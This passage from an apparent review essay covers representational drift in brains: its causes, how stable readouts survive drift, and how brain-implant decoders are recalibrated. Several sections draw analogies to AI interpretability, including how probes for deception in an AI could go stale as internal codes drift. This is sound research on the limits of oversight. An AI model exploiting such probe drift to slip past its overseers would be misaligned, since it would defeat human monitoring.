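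So a digital system with perfectly reliable memory could still drift, as long as it kept learning from varied examples and had equally good solutions to move between. Qin and colleagues tested a related network whose task has a single best solution, and its code stabilized despite the noise. In the example with two weights, a mild penalty on large weights would have a similar effect, because 1 and 1 give the smallest sum of squares. How much a machine drifted would therefore depend partly on choices its designers made for other reasons.

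The speed of drift also depends on the inputs. In the version that rotates freely, each direction in which the inputs vary contributes to the speed of rotation in proportion to 1/*λ*², where *λ* is the variance along that direction. One simulation used variances of 4.5, 3.5 and 1, and the direction with the smallest variance accounts for 88 percent of the sum. In this model, then, the least stable part of the code represents whatever varies least in the network's inputs. This would make an auditor's work harder if the property of interest were rare.

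Qin and colleagues also compared their model with recordings of CA1 place cells from 13 animals. In the recordings, place fields close together tended to move in the same direction from one day to the next, and fields far apart tended to move in opposite directions. The model reproduces this pattern, whereas the movements would be unrelated if each field took its own random walk. The pattern is good evidence that something constrains how place cells drift together, but it does not identify the source of the noise.

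### Slow changes in excitability

A neuron's response can also change while all its synapses stay the same. Its excitability, or how easily input makes it fire, varies over days as the proteins in the cell change and other brain areas influence it. In a neuron considered alone, changes in excitability should only make responses stronger or weaker. But *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) shows that in a connected network they can also change what a neuron appears to respond to most strongly.

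Haimerl and Machens started with six neurons that inhibit one another while jointly tracking an input. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it fires less and so inhibits its neighbors less. The neighbors take over part of its range, and their preferred inputs shift toward the one it used to cover. If it falls silent, the others compensate almost completely, and a readout with fixed weights recovers the input with only slightly larger errors. Haimerl and Machens then simulated 2,592 neurons with small random changes in excitability each day. Neurons dropped out and returned about as often as in real recordings.

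Experiments can distinguish their model from Qin and colleagues'. In their model, the synapses fix each neuron's underlying preference, so changes in excitability can shift its apparent preference only so far. The noisy synapses in Qin and colleagues' model set no such limit, and after long enough a neuron is equally likely to prefer anything. Haimerl and Machens find limited shifts in recordings from monkey motor cortex, where changes in preferred direction cluster around zero and become rare well before 90 degrees.

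Other recordings look more like drift without a limit. The movements of place fields in the data that Qin and colleagues analyzed eventually resembled a random reshuffling of the cells, and so did those of activity peaks in the parietal cortex. But many of those cells lost one field and gained another, which isn't quite the gradual shift the prediction concerns. Tuning in the visual cortex drifts by 0.3 degrees a day, so a month is too short to show whether there is a limit.

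The best experimental evidence that excitability plays a role in drift comes from the virtual-reality study by Climer, Dombeck and colleagues, *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*. They found that a place cell's excitability was the best predictor of how much it would drift over the following days, with more excitable cells drifting less. This correlation doesn't settle which model is right, because neurons with stronger responses also drift more slowly in Qin and colleagues' networks, where all the noise is in the synapses.

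In an artificial network, the closest equivalent of excitability is a unit's bias, a learned number that sets how readily the unit becomes active. The bias changes only when the learning algorithm updates it, so fluctuating excitability would cause drift in a digital system only if someone built the fluctuations in.

### Elapsed time or experience

Drift should depend on how much time has passed if it comes from cells replacing their parts, and on what the animal has done if it comes from learning. In *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift in dorsal CA1*, Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2023) separated time from experience within a single day by having mice run on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. The longer a mouse ran on a track, the more its place code for that track changed, regardless of the time between visits. With experience,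 fewer cells acted as place cells, but the code carried more information about location. Khatib and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus was updating its memories rather than passively losing them.

Time and experience both contribute to drift over weeks. Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) recorded hippocampal cells in mice that visited two familiar environments at different intervals (*Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*). The passage of time changed how active the cells were, and experience changed where in the environment they fired. These changes in firing location were specific to each environment and largely independent of the changes in activity.

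Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, suggest that passive processes such as molecular turnover might explain the effect of time, and that Hebbian learning might explain the effect of experience. They also point out that an active animal inevitably varies its behavior. Khatib's and Geva's teams both checked that particular differences in behavior did not explain their results, but no experiment can give a mouse more experience without also making its behavior more varied.

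The pattern is different outside the hippocampus. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* describes mice that had mastered a task and then either performed it every day for a week or spent the week without it. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, changed by the same small amount in both cases. Schoonover and colleagues found that daily exposure to an odor slowed drift in the piriform cortex. Eppler and colleagues describe a model by Devalle and others that could reconcile some of these findings. In that model, encountering a stimulus again can speed up or slow drift, depending on how much the animal learns about other stimuli in between.

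The brain remains active during sleep, when groups of hippocampal cells that were active together in the day become active together again. Bollmann, Baracskay and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep stages antagonistically modulate reactivation drift*, followed such groups in rats and found that they gradually changed from their pre-sleep form to the form seen after sleep. Slow-wave sleep sped up this change, and REM sleep counteracted it. The elapsed time that experimenters measure therefore includes periods when the brain is reorganizing its codes.

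Elapsed time alone would not change a digital system. A copy left on a disk for a year would keep exactly the same weights. Drift depends on the number and size of the updates, so a machine that learned much faster than a mouse could drift as much in an afternoon as the mouse does in a month. It could also drift while otherwise idle if its designers had it replay old experiences.

### Learning something else

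Drift may be a side effect of learning. The same neurons help to represent many different things, so learning something new could change synapses that older codes also use and shift those codes slightly. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, call this a leading hypothesis and test it. They recorded mice over weeks of repeated visits to a familiar track, and put them in a novel environment for an hour after each visit. If new learning caused drift, the place cells for the familiar track should have drifted faster than usual, but they drifted more slowly.

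Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that each memory occupies its own area in the space of possible activity patterns, and that the areas occupied by other memories limit how far it can move. The theory of equally good solutions allows a similar explanation, since each additional thing a network must represent further constrains its weights. Under either explanation, a brain that learned more would have less room to drift. But an hour in a new place also gives a mouse more exercise and stimulation, and perhaps different sleep, so learning may not be the only thing that differed.

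The result is strong evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, at least in CA1. Drift could still be related to learning, because Khatib and colleagues' findings suggest that mice keep learning about the familiar track itself.

Of the candidate causes, this is the one an artificial network would most obviously share. Training such a network on a new task can destroy its ability to do an old one, because both tasks depend on the same weights. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Milder interference could shift old features without destroying them. In these mice, new learning also seems to have stabilized old features. Whether it could do the same in an artificial network depends on the learning rule and on what the network continues to practice.

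### Turning drift down

Until recently, nobody could change the rate of drift without also changing what the animal experienced. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly experienced familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. Neuroscientists think that these granule cells help an animal tell similar experiences apart.

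*Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization* reports that inhibiting granule cells in the dentate gyrus made CA1's maps more stable in familiar environments but not in new ones. Inhibiting mossy cells, which are also in the dentate gyrus, made the maps less stable, but only in new environments.

GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up steadily during each one. Synaptic wear is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should continue throughout an episode. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Khatib and colleagues' finding that drift increases with running. Both findings could be right if longer running leads to a larger change at the next transition, but a separate experiment would have to test this. Some drift remained when the granule cells were inhibited, so random turnover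 and fluctuating excitability may still contribute.

This kind of drift might not require changes to the synapses within CA1, since a different upstream signal on each visit could be enough. An artificial system would drift in this way only if it had a component, designed or learned in training, that gave similar episodes different codes. Its internal activity could then change between sessions while its weights stayed frozen, and checking the weights would not reveal the change.

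### Nuisance, by-product or useful

*Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a review of how the brain stores memories, mentions three views of drift. Drift may be a flaw that the brain has to compensate for, an aid to continual learning, or a way of marking when things happened. The argument for the first view is that living cells have to replace their parts. In their 2022 review, Driscoll and colleagues accept that drift could be biologically inevitable. They add that it affects the activity that carries information about the task, so the brain must have some way to counteract it.

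They also propose choosing between the views by measuring drift in several regions of the same animals during the same task. Similar rates everywhere would suggest that drift is an inevitable feature of biological networks, while faster drift in the areas that combine information would suggest a link with learning. Van der Veldt and colleagues' rough ranking of regions suggests a link with learning, but it compares different animals doing different things.

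Drift may be a by-product of learning that is neither harmful nor useful. Eppler and colleagues describe a model by Ratzon and others in which a network keeps moving between equally good solutions after it has learned a task, and gradually settles into ones where fewer neurons are active. Khatib and colleagues saw something similar in mice, whose codes used fewer place cells as the animals gained experience. This kind of drift isn't a pure random walk, because it tends toward sparser activity.

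Those who think drift is useful often start from the finding that the neurons most excitable when a memory forms are the most likely to join it, as *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* explains. If the most excitable neurons change from week to week, new memories will mostly use different cells and do less damage to old ones. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that drift might also help the brain to forget, by gradually eroding associations that an animal never uses again.

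The evidence that drift marks time comes from the mice that practiced on two tracks. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* reports that part of the change in the code was the same for both tracks, while the place fields did not move. Sadeh and Clopath attribute this shared part to gradual changes in how active the cells were. The state of the whole population could therefore indicate roughly when a visit to either track took place.

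But anything that changes steadily carries information about the date, so finding that information in drift doesn't show that the brain uses it. GoodSmith and colleagues make a better case that drift has a function, because they found that it depends on cells thought to separate similar experiences and occurs mostly between experiences. The decisive test would be whether mice with less drift confuse one visit with another more often, as they should if drift keeps experiences apart.

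A digital system would not need drift to mark time, because it can store a date with each record. It would benefit more from protection against overwriting old memories. In University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds*, Climer suggests that the fluidity of memory could be related to why brains can keep learning new things when AI struggles to. If he is right, suppressing drift to make a brain-like system easier to interpret might also make it worse at learning.

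## What stays constant, and how the brain keeps reading a drifting code

A mouse whose parietal neurons have mostly changed their tuning still turns the correct way at the end of the corridor. Either the brain areas that rely on those neurons are insensitive to the changes, or they adjust to them. Recordings suggest that a readout with fixed weights can tolerate much of the drift, but something has to correct for the rest. Nobody has yet observed this correction in an animal, so ideas about how it works come from simulations and calculations on recorded data.

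### Null space and geometry

Two neurons might fire 3 and 0 times a second at the start of a corridor, and 0 and 4 times a second at the end. A readout that adds the two rates gets 3 at the start and 4 at the end. If the pattern for the start then drifts from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the first neuron falls silent there and the second fires instead, but the sum is still 3.

The change, (−3, 3), lies in the readout's null space, the set of all changes in activity that leave the readout's result the same. A change is in this set if the neurons' changes, each multiplied by that neuron's weight, add up to zero. Here, 1 × (−3) + 1 × 3 = 0. A single weighted sum of 100 neurons has a null space of 99 dimensions, so the neurons' activity can drift in many ways without changing the result.

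Representational geometry is the set of distances or angles between the patterns that represent different things. The distance between (3, 0) and (0, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the drift just described shrank it to 1. So drift in the null space can leave a readout unchanged and still distort the geometry.

A readout can also fail while the geometry stays intact. If the two neurons swap roles completely, the patterns become (0, 3) and (4, 0), and the distance is still 5. But a readout that uses only the first neuron now returns 0 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the end, where it used to return 3 and 0, so its output identifies each end as the other. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* points out that rotating a whole code also leaves its geometry intact.

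A code described as "stable at the population level" may be drifting in a readout's null space, or it may be rotating while keeping its geometry. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read the code, because drift in the null space requires no adjustment, whereas a rotated code is readable only to someone who can work out its new orientation.

### Relations that last for weeks

Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, looked for lasting relations among 4,070 CA1 cells in five mice. The mice knew two enclosures of different shapes. The researchers recorded one 20-minute session a day for 32 days, in either one of these enclosures or one of four intermediate shapes. The intermediate shapes mattered because two very different enclosures produce unrelated maps from the outset, leaving little structure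 for drift to distort.

The researchers compared the maps from every pair of sessions and placed the sessions as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. The sessions spread out by date along one line and by the shape of the enclosure along another. In every mouse, the angle between the lines was between 85 and 100 degrees, so changes over time were nearly orthogonal to the changes that marked which kind of enclosure the mouse was in. The drift also had almost the same direction in both familiar enclosures. In simulations, only drift shared by all the environments reproduced this arrangement. When the map of each environment drifted separately, the maps moved apart.

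Keinath and colleagues then tested whether the context could still be read from the maps. They used the maps from six consecutive days as templates and matched each session from another time to the template it most resembled. This worked about as well across gaps of 19 days or more as across short ones. The resemblance to the best template kept falling, but a map can move far from all six templates and still be closest to the right one.

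This test is easy to pass because it only has to rank the templates. A monitor that raises an alarm when resemblance exceeds a fixed level would have been more likely to miss its target as the resemblance fell. The right angles also call for some caution, since a two-dimensional plot that preserves only the order of the similarities can't show every direction in which thousands of cells changed. The geometry also changed during the experiment. The maps of the two familiar enclosures became less alike, perhaps because the mice were still learning to tell them apart.

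*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger recording from the cortex. The team imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four regions over 47 days while six mice went around a figure-8 maze. The correlation between the population's patterns for the same place fell from 0.47 between neighboring sessions to 0.12 between the most distant ones. The fitted curve approached roughly zero, which suggests that no part of the code was permanent. But the changes were consistent with an orthogonal transformation, a rotation or reflection of all the patterns together, which preserves the distances between the patterns for different places.

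The four regions also drifted together. When one region's code had changed more than its usual rate predicted, the others' codes tended to have as well, even after the researchers accounted for changes in behavior. But the reward switched from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so some of the later change could be due to learning.

Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, found similar evidence in people. They analyzed brain scans of volunteers who looked at natural scenes over many months. A model of how the visual cortex responds to images fitted less well the further apart the sessions were, but the dissimilarities between responses to different images stayed the same. However, each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so these data can't show whether individual cells swapped roles.

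### When the neurons fire

How much a code seems to drift also depends on what researchers measure. Most count how often a neuron fires and ignore exactly when it fires. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) also analyzed spike timing in *Temporal coding carries more stable cortical visual representations than firing rate*. They implanted very thin, flexible electrodes in the visual cortex of five mice and tracked 1,204 neurons over 15 consecutive days, while the mice saw nearly 12,000 images a day.

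One neuron, for example, kept firing between 100 and 300 milliseconds after stripes appeared if they moved in one direction, but not in the opposite direction. For each neuron, the researchers chose the three timing patterns that best distinguished the images. Tuning defined by these patterns drifted less than tuning defined by firing rate for all four kinds of image in the experiment. Zhu and colleagues measured timing from the moment an image appeared, not relative to brain waves, although Rice University's *‘Rhythm beats volume’* describes it as a rhythm.

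Drift hardly fell when the researchers used simpler summaries of the same time courses, or the time courses themselves. In a more demanding test, they fitted readouts on the first seven days and used them unchanged on the next eight. Adding timing reduced errors for every kind of image. It slowed the growth of errors for natural scenes and stationary stripes, but not for moving stripes or for small patches of stripes in different positions.

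Sotomayor-Gómez, Battaglia and Vinck (2025), in *Firing rates in visual cortex show representational drift*, also found steadier timing, using a different method. They compared when neurons fired relative to one another as animals watched natural videos. Firing rates drifted substantially between repetitions, but the sequence in which the neurons fired stayed stable. Ordinary artificial networks have no spikes to time, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that someone interpreting a network who finds a lot of drift should try measuring something else before concluding that nothing is stable.

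### How far fixed weights can go

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, measured how much a readout would have to change to keep up with drift, which the experiments above did not do. They used Driscoll and colleagues' recordings from the parietal cortex and fitted linear readouts, which neuroscientists usually call decoders, to recover the mouse's position, speed and heading from at most a few hundred neurons. On a single day, the position estimate was off by an average of 47 centimeters in a maze 4.5 meters long, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing.

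About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to do reasonably well on any given day, but the best ten kept changing. No mouse had more than 1 percent of its cells stay in the top tenth throughout. Choosing the neurons that have been reliable so far therefore does not solve the problem of drift.

A readout fitted on one day did worse the further from that day the researchers tested it. Fixed weights might still work, because many sets of weights do about equally well on any one day, and fitting to that day alone doesn't favor the sets that will keep working on others. So Rule and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all of a mouse's sessions together, using 101 to 146 neurons that they could track for one to two weeks.

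In all four mice, these multi-day readouts recovered the behavior fairly accurately, though significantly less so than readouts fitted separately for each day. They also did much better than similar readouts on synthetic data whose code drifted randomly at a matching rate. In three of the mice, the researchers could reproduce the result by restricting the synthetic drift to 14–26 dimensions, around a fifth of those available. When drift is limited to a few dimensions, a readout can rely on the others.

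But some of the drift was outside the null space. Rule and colleagues measured the drift's alignment with other directions in neural activity, on a scale where 0 is the alignment expected by chance and 1 is perfect alignment. The alignment was 0.36 with the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial. It was 0.15 with the directions that carried information about position, which is small but above the range expected by chance. They conclude that drift will eventually make any readout with fixed weights fail.

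Even the multi-day readout had an advantage over any real reader in the brain, because the researchers chose its weights using data from every day. A real reader has to work on each day without data from later days.

To find out how much adjustment was necessary, they gave each day its own weights and added a penalty for changing them. The procedure minimizes

(1 − *λ*) × (squared errors on all days) + *λ* × (squared changes in weights between days)

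With *λ* = 0, each day has its own best weights. As *λ* approaches 1, the weights become the same on all days. At intermediate values, letting the weights change by about 12 to 25 percent per session was enough to nearly match the daily readouts.

This calculation also uses data from all the days at once, which a brain can't do. Rule and colleagues therefore tried a simple error-correcting rule, known as least mean squares, that learns from one moment to the next. It changes each weight *w* by

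Δ*w* = *η* × (*s* − *ŝ*) × *r*

Here *r* is the activity of the neuron that the weight multiplies, *ŝ* is the readout's estimate, *s* is the true value, and *η* is the learning rate. If the estimate is too low, the rule raises the weights of the active neurons, and the most active ones get the largest increase. The change at each synapse depends only on its own input and the error.

In the earlier example, a feature rotates by 60 degrees to (0.5, 0.866), and the stale readout with weights (1, 0) returns 0.5 instead of 1. With *η* = 0.1, the weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866), or about (0.025, 0.043), and the next estimate is 0.55. Each repetition removes a tenth of the remaining error. Recovering the rotated weights, (0.5, 0.866), also requires examples of the other feature on its own, so that the readout learns to return 0 for it.

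On the mouse data, the rule performed about as well as the multi-day readout while changing the weights by roughly 10 percent a day. To do as well on the randomly drifting data, it would have needed to change them by 93 percent a day. A neuron in the cortex has at least ten times as many inputs as these readouts did, which should make it easier to compensate for drift. When the researchers pooled 1,238 cells from different mice, the necessary change fell below 4 percent a day, a rate that is plausible for real synapses.

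### Readouts that teach themselves

The error-correcting rule needs the true value, *s*. An experimenter gets it from the virtual maze, but a neuron deep in the brain has no such source. O'Leary and colleagues (2019) had earlier proposed that connected brain regions might correct one another, because drift in one region creates a mismatch with the others' predictions.

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, developed this into a model that needs no outside teacher. They simulated 100 drifting neurons that encoded location on a circular track, and a readout neuron that had learned to fire at one place. With fixed weights, the readout kept its preferred place at first but fired less and less, because it depended on a particular set of inputs firing together and some of those inputs had changed.

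In their model, each neuron has a target for how much its firing varies, and falling below the target switches on learning. Apart from a small constant decay, each weight then changes in proportion to

*δ* × (⟨*r* × *y*⟩ − *w*)

where *δ* is the shortfall, *y* is the readout's own firing, and the angle brackets mean an average over all locations. The true value *s* has disappeared, and the readout's own output has taken its place. This makes the rule a form of Hebbian learning.

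A readout can keep its preferred place because drift replaces its inputs a few at a time. Suppose a readout has ten inputs that all fire at the same place, and one drops out while another neuron begins to fire there. The nine remaining inputs still drive the readout at the right moments, so the new neuron's synapse grows. If this happens repeatedly, the readout can end up with ten entirely different inputs and the same preferred place. This would fail if all ten changed at once, because no old inputs would remain to drive the readout at the right moments while the new synapses grew.

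In the simulations, a single readout kept its preferred location through two complete replacements of its inputs. Over longer periods it lost that preference, because Hebbian learning favors whichever locations cause the most variation in the inputs. Making several readouts compete kept their preferences diverse, but they sometimes swapped preferred locations. The readouts were most stable when they had an internal model, a set of fixed connections that stored how their activities normally go together. If one readout's activity didn't fit with the others', the model corrected it, and the corrected activity served as the training signal. The readouts then kept their preferences through many replacements of the code.

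This solution assumes that the connections in the internal model don't drift, which may be reasonable for some parts of the brain. The model must also become active often enough to correct errors while they are small. Rule and O'Leary did not address how the internal model is learned or updated. That is a large omission for a system that keeps revising its world model, because the internal model that keeps the readouts steady would itself be changing.

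In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) examined how well any unsupervised readout could follow a drifting code. They simulated one that was given the code on the first day and only neural activity afterwards. Neurons with similar tuning tend to be active together, so a change in which neurons are active together indicates that some of them have changed tuning. The adaptive readout stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance.

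Micou and O'Leary's method worked better when a few neurons made large jumps than when every neuron moved a little, because small changes are easy to mistake for noise. They found such jumps in recordings from the parietal and visual cortex, especially where drift was fast. They present the method as a benchmark and leave open whether brains do anything similar.

### Reading from outside

If these accounts are roughly right, the brain continually relearns how to read the code, while a scientist's readout from the first day stays fixed. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a readout of firing rates fitted on the first seven days became worse at recognizing images later on, but one refitted each day on the previous seven did not.

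The relearning inside the brain is still an inference. The behavior might depend on steadier areas elsewhere, and Keinath and colleagues think a readout of context could work for weeks without retraining. Relearning is easier to establish in an artificial network, where researchers can see all the weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes simple linear networks whose weights wander at random among equally good settings. The later weights adjust to changes in the earlier ones, but a linear readout fitted to the hidden units at the start deteriorates rapidly.

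If a system keeps performing well, that shows that its internal readers have adapted to the drift, but not that an interpreter's probe is still accurate. Ordinary training corrects the internal readers because their mistakes affect the output, but a probe's mistakes don't, so nothing corrects them.

An interpreter can also retrain the probe. This is easy for a mouse's position, which a computer records, but much harder for a property such as an intention to deceive, because someone must first find examples whose true labels are known. A self-teaching probe would not need new labels, but it would learn from its own output. Rule and O'Leary warn that their readouts can absorb biased predictions in this way, and a probe that misidentified deception at the start could keep making the same mistake.

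A more hopeful reply is that interpreters should describe the geometry of a code instead of labeling units or fixed directions. If "cat" keeps the same distances to "dog" and "chair" while all three move, a map of those distances would stay accurate longer than any list of units. The recordings partly support this. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) reports that the angles between responses to different stimuli changed only subtly and stayed within a restricted range. But odor representations in the piriform cortex did not keep their similarities, and the maps in Keinath and colleagues' mice moved apart, so preserved geometry is common but not universal.

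The geometry of the code also doesn't determine what each pattern means. Suppose the patterns for north, east, south and west form the corners of a square. If the code makes a quarter turn, every distance stays the same, but the pattern that used to mean north now means east. Rule and O'Leary's readouts drifted this way on the circular track, where every place has the same relations to the rest, but not in a T-shaped maze, which lacks that symmetry. The left and right halves of the figure-8 maze are so similar that the activity patterns for the two reward zones lay close together, and a mirror image of the whole code would have nearly the same distances.

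To relabel the code, an interpreter needs some inputs with known meanings as anchors. If the code has only rotated or been reflected, working out the transformation requires as many independent anchors as the code has dimensions. Two are enough for the compass. For a network whose activity fills thousands of dimensions, the interpreter would need thousands, unless there is good reason to think that the change involved only a few of those dimensions.

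So an interpretation based on geometry would probably last longer than one based on units, but it would still need regular checks against known inputs. If those checks showed that the distances between the representations of those inputs had changed, the code would have done more than rotate, and a concept might have acquired a new meaning. It is hard to tell from these recordings how often this would happen in a system that was learning something new, since nearly all of them come from animals repeating what they already knew.

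## How brain implants cope with changing signals

A brain implant that lets a paralyzed person move a cursor or speak is the closest working example of an external readout attached to a network that never stops learning. This readout, called a decoder, turns recorded brain activity into an output. The brain retrains its own readouts, but engineers have to keep the decoder up to date. The evidence on how to do this comes from monkeys and a small number of people, mostly with electrodes in the areas of cortex that control movement.

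### From activity to a cursor or a sentence

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes work with T5, a man with a spinal cord injury who has two 96-electrode grids implanted in the hand area of his motor cortex. T5 moves a cursor by trying to move his hand as if using a joystick. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which gives 192 numbers. A decoder computes one weighted sum of these numbers for the cursor's horizontal velocity and another for its vertical velocity. To fit the weights, the researchers show T5 a target and assume that he is always trying to move straight toward it.

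*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant used by a man known as T15. ALS has left him paralyzed and made his speech very hard to understand. He has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls the speech muscles. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then finds the most probable words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

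### Why a decoder goes stale

Neurons in the motor cortex often fire most for movements in one preferred direction. Wilson and colleagues describe the activity *x* at an electrode as

*x* = *b* + *a* × cos(*p* − *θ*)

where *θ* is the direction in which T5 is trying to move, *p* is the preferred direction, *b* is the baseline and *a* is the strength of the tuning. With *b* = 10, *a* = 5 and a preference for rightward movement, the electrode registers 15 for right, 10 for up and 5 for left. If the baseline rises to 14, all three numbers go up by 4, and the decoder adds a constant pull to the cursor. Subtracting the new average removes it. If the preferred direction turns from right to up, the electrode registers 10 for right and 15 for up, and the decoder mistakes upward attempts for rightward ones. A new average does not help with that.

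Both changes were large in 73 sessions that T5 completed over five years. After one to two weeks, the constant pull was typically 79 percent as strong as his greatest effort to move the cursor. The weights of a newly fitted decoder pointed about 71 degrees away from those of the old one. Part of this angle is noise, because decoders fitted to different parts of the same session differed by about 41 degrees.

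Tuning at an electrode can change even if no neuron has changed. The electrode may have shifted and begun to record a neighboring cell with a different preference, or it may have lost a cell. T5's threshold crossings pool all the neurons near an electrode, so they can't distinguish these cases. *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in recordings from six monkeys, turnover in the recorded neurons could explain much of the change. The user's behavior can change too. T15 gradually switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, because it took less effort.

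Of the changes that make implant decoders fail, only a real change in a neuron's tuning has a counterpart in an AI whose every unit can be read. The speed at which decoders fail is therefore a poor guide to how soon a probe would fail, and it probably makes drift look faster than it is. The failure rate also varies a good deal between people. In three of T15's four electrode grids, the pattern of which electrodes became more active during speech stayed similar over 18 months (cosine similarity above 0.6). But that measure only compares speaking with resting, so the tuning to particular sounds could have changed much more.

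Coarser signals seem to last longer. Electrodes on the surface of the brain each pick up the summed activity of many thousands of neurons. According to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a person with ALS used a grid of these electrodes to give six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. T15 can say much more than that. A similar trade-off between stability and detail may apply to an AI, where a probe for a broad distinction could outlast a probe for a fine one.

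### Retraining on known answers

The simplest remedy is supervised recalibration. The user stops what they are doing and moves the cursor to targets the software chooses, or attempts sentences it displays, and the software refits the decoder to the new activity. This works whatever the cause of the change, as long as the signal still carries the information the decoder needs, but it takes time. T15 at first spent an average of 17 minutes a day calibrating his cursor. A recurrent neural network, which uses recent as well as current activity, later cut this to 9 minutes.

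### Learning from corrected output

A decoder can also learn from its own output if something else corrects it first. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested this on participant T5, who wrote by imagining the hand movements for each letter. Suppose he writes "the dog barked" and the decoder produces "tha dog barked". A language model changes the unlikely word to "the". The software treats the corrected sentence as the truth and trains the decoder to output "e" for the activity it had read as "a". It mixes in examples from earlier days so that the decoder doesn't forget them. The update after each sentence took about nine seconds.

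T5 tested the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. A frozen decoder got 26.5 percent of the words wrong on average, compared with 6.2 percent for one that kept updating itself. In a later analysis of the recordings, the error rate was 2.1 percent with training on the true sentences and 3.7 percent with training on the corrected ones.

When Fan and colleagues removed the language model and trained the decoder on its own raw output, the share of wrong letters rose from 4.8 to 19.2 percent. The language model contributes knowledge of English that the decoder can't get from its own output. But the decoder's output must already be mostly right, because errors that remain in the corrected sentences carry over into the decoder.

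Wilson and colleagues did something similar for the cursor, where there is no text to correct. Their software divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and estimates which square T5 was aiming for at each moment, assuming that he steers roughly toward his target and that targets seldom change. It then refits the decoder to these inferred targets, giving more weight to the more certain ones. In a 28-day test, this decoder consistently beat a fixed one that only had its baselines corrected.

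However, T5 reached targets faster with the fixed decoder on day 28 than on day 14, taking an average of 3.6 seconds instead of 6.8. His neural activity had apparently moved back toward its earlier pattern, so at least some of the change was not cumulative and would not count as drift.

T15's speech decoder also updates itself in the background while he talks. Over 19 months he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, and in prompted tests the decoder reached 99.2 percent word accuracy. Everyday conversation was harder, and he rated 53 percent of his sentences as exactly right without correction and 92 percent as at least mostly right after any corrections. Because the decoder kept learning, we can't tell from these figures how long a frozen one would have stayed accurate.

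### Rotating today's activity back

Realignment leaves the decoder alone and transforms the activity before it gets there. Engineers first compress the recordings into a few numbers that capture how the electrodes' activity varies together. Gallego and colleagues used ten for the primary motor cortex. The engineers then look for the rotation that best maps today's numbers onto those of a reference day:

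minimize ‖*A* − *BQ*‖² over all *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

*A* is a table of numbers from the reference day, *B* is the matching table from today, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The condition on *Q* allows only rotations and reflections, so the procedure cannot stretch the activity to force a fit. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of *B*ᵀ*A* is *USV*ᵀ, the best *Q* is *UV*ᵀ.

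If every pattern has only rotated by 60 degrees since the reference day, the best *Q* rotates them all back with zero remaining error, and the old decoder works again.

The calculation requires each row of *B* to correspond to the same row of *A*. One way to arrange this is to match moments of the same movement on different days, as Gallego and colleagues did. They used canonical correlation analysis, a related method that also allows linear changes other than rotation. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* that everyday movements rarely have the clear beginnings and ends that this matching needs.

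In *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) matched electrodes instead, so each row lists how strongly one electrode takes part in each shared pattern of activity. Their method does not require information about what the user intends, but some electrodes must have kept the same relation to the shared patterns to serve as anchors. Both kinds of matching assume that the important activity has few dimensions, that its structure has survived, and that a linear map can undo the change.

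In monkeys these assumptions often hold. Gallego and colleagues studied monkeys reaching for targets over periods of up to two years. Before alignment, one animal's compressed activity was 38 percent as similar across days as it was within a day. Alignment raised this to 93 percent. A decoder fitted on one day then predicted hand movement on other days almost as well as one newly fitted on those days. Alignment worked much less well when the researchers distorted the activity with a nonlinear transformation, so the method does not simply find a match in any data. Degenhart and colleagues used their version of alignment while monkeys controlled a cursor, and restored good control after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings.

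This is good evidence that the activity behind a practiced movement keeps its structure, but weaker evidence that realignment can undo drift, because much of the change that realignment corrected in Gallego and colleagues' recordings came from the electrodes picking up different neurons.

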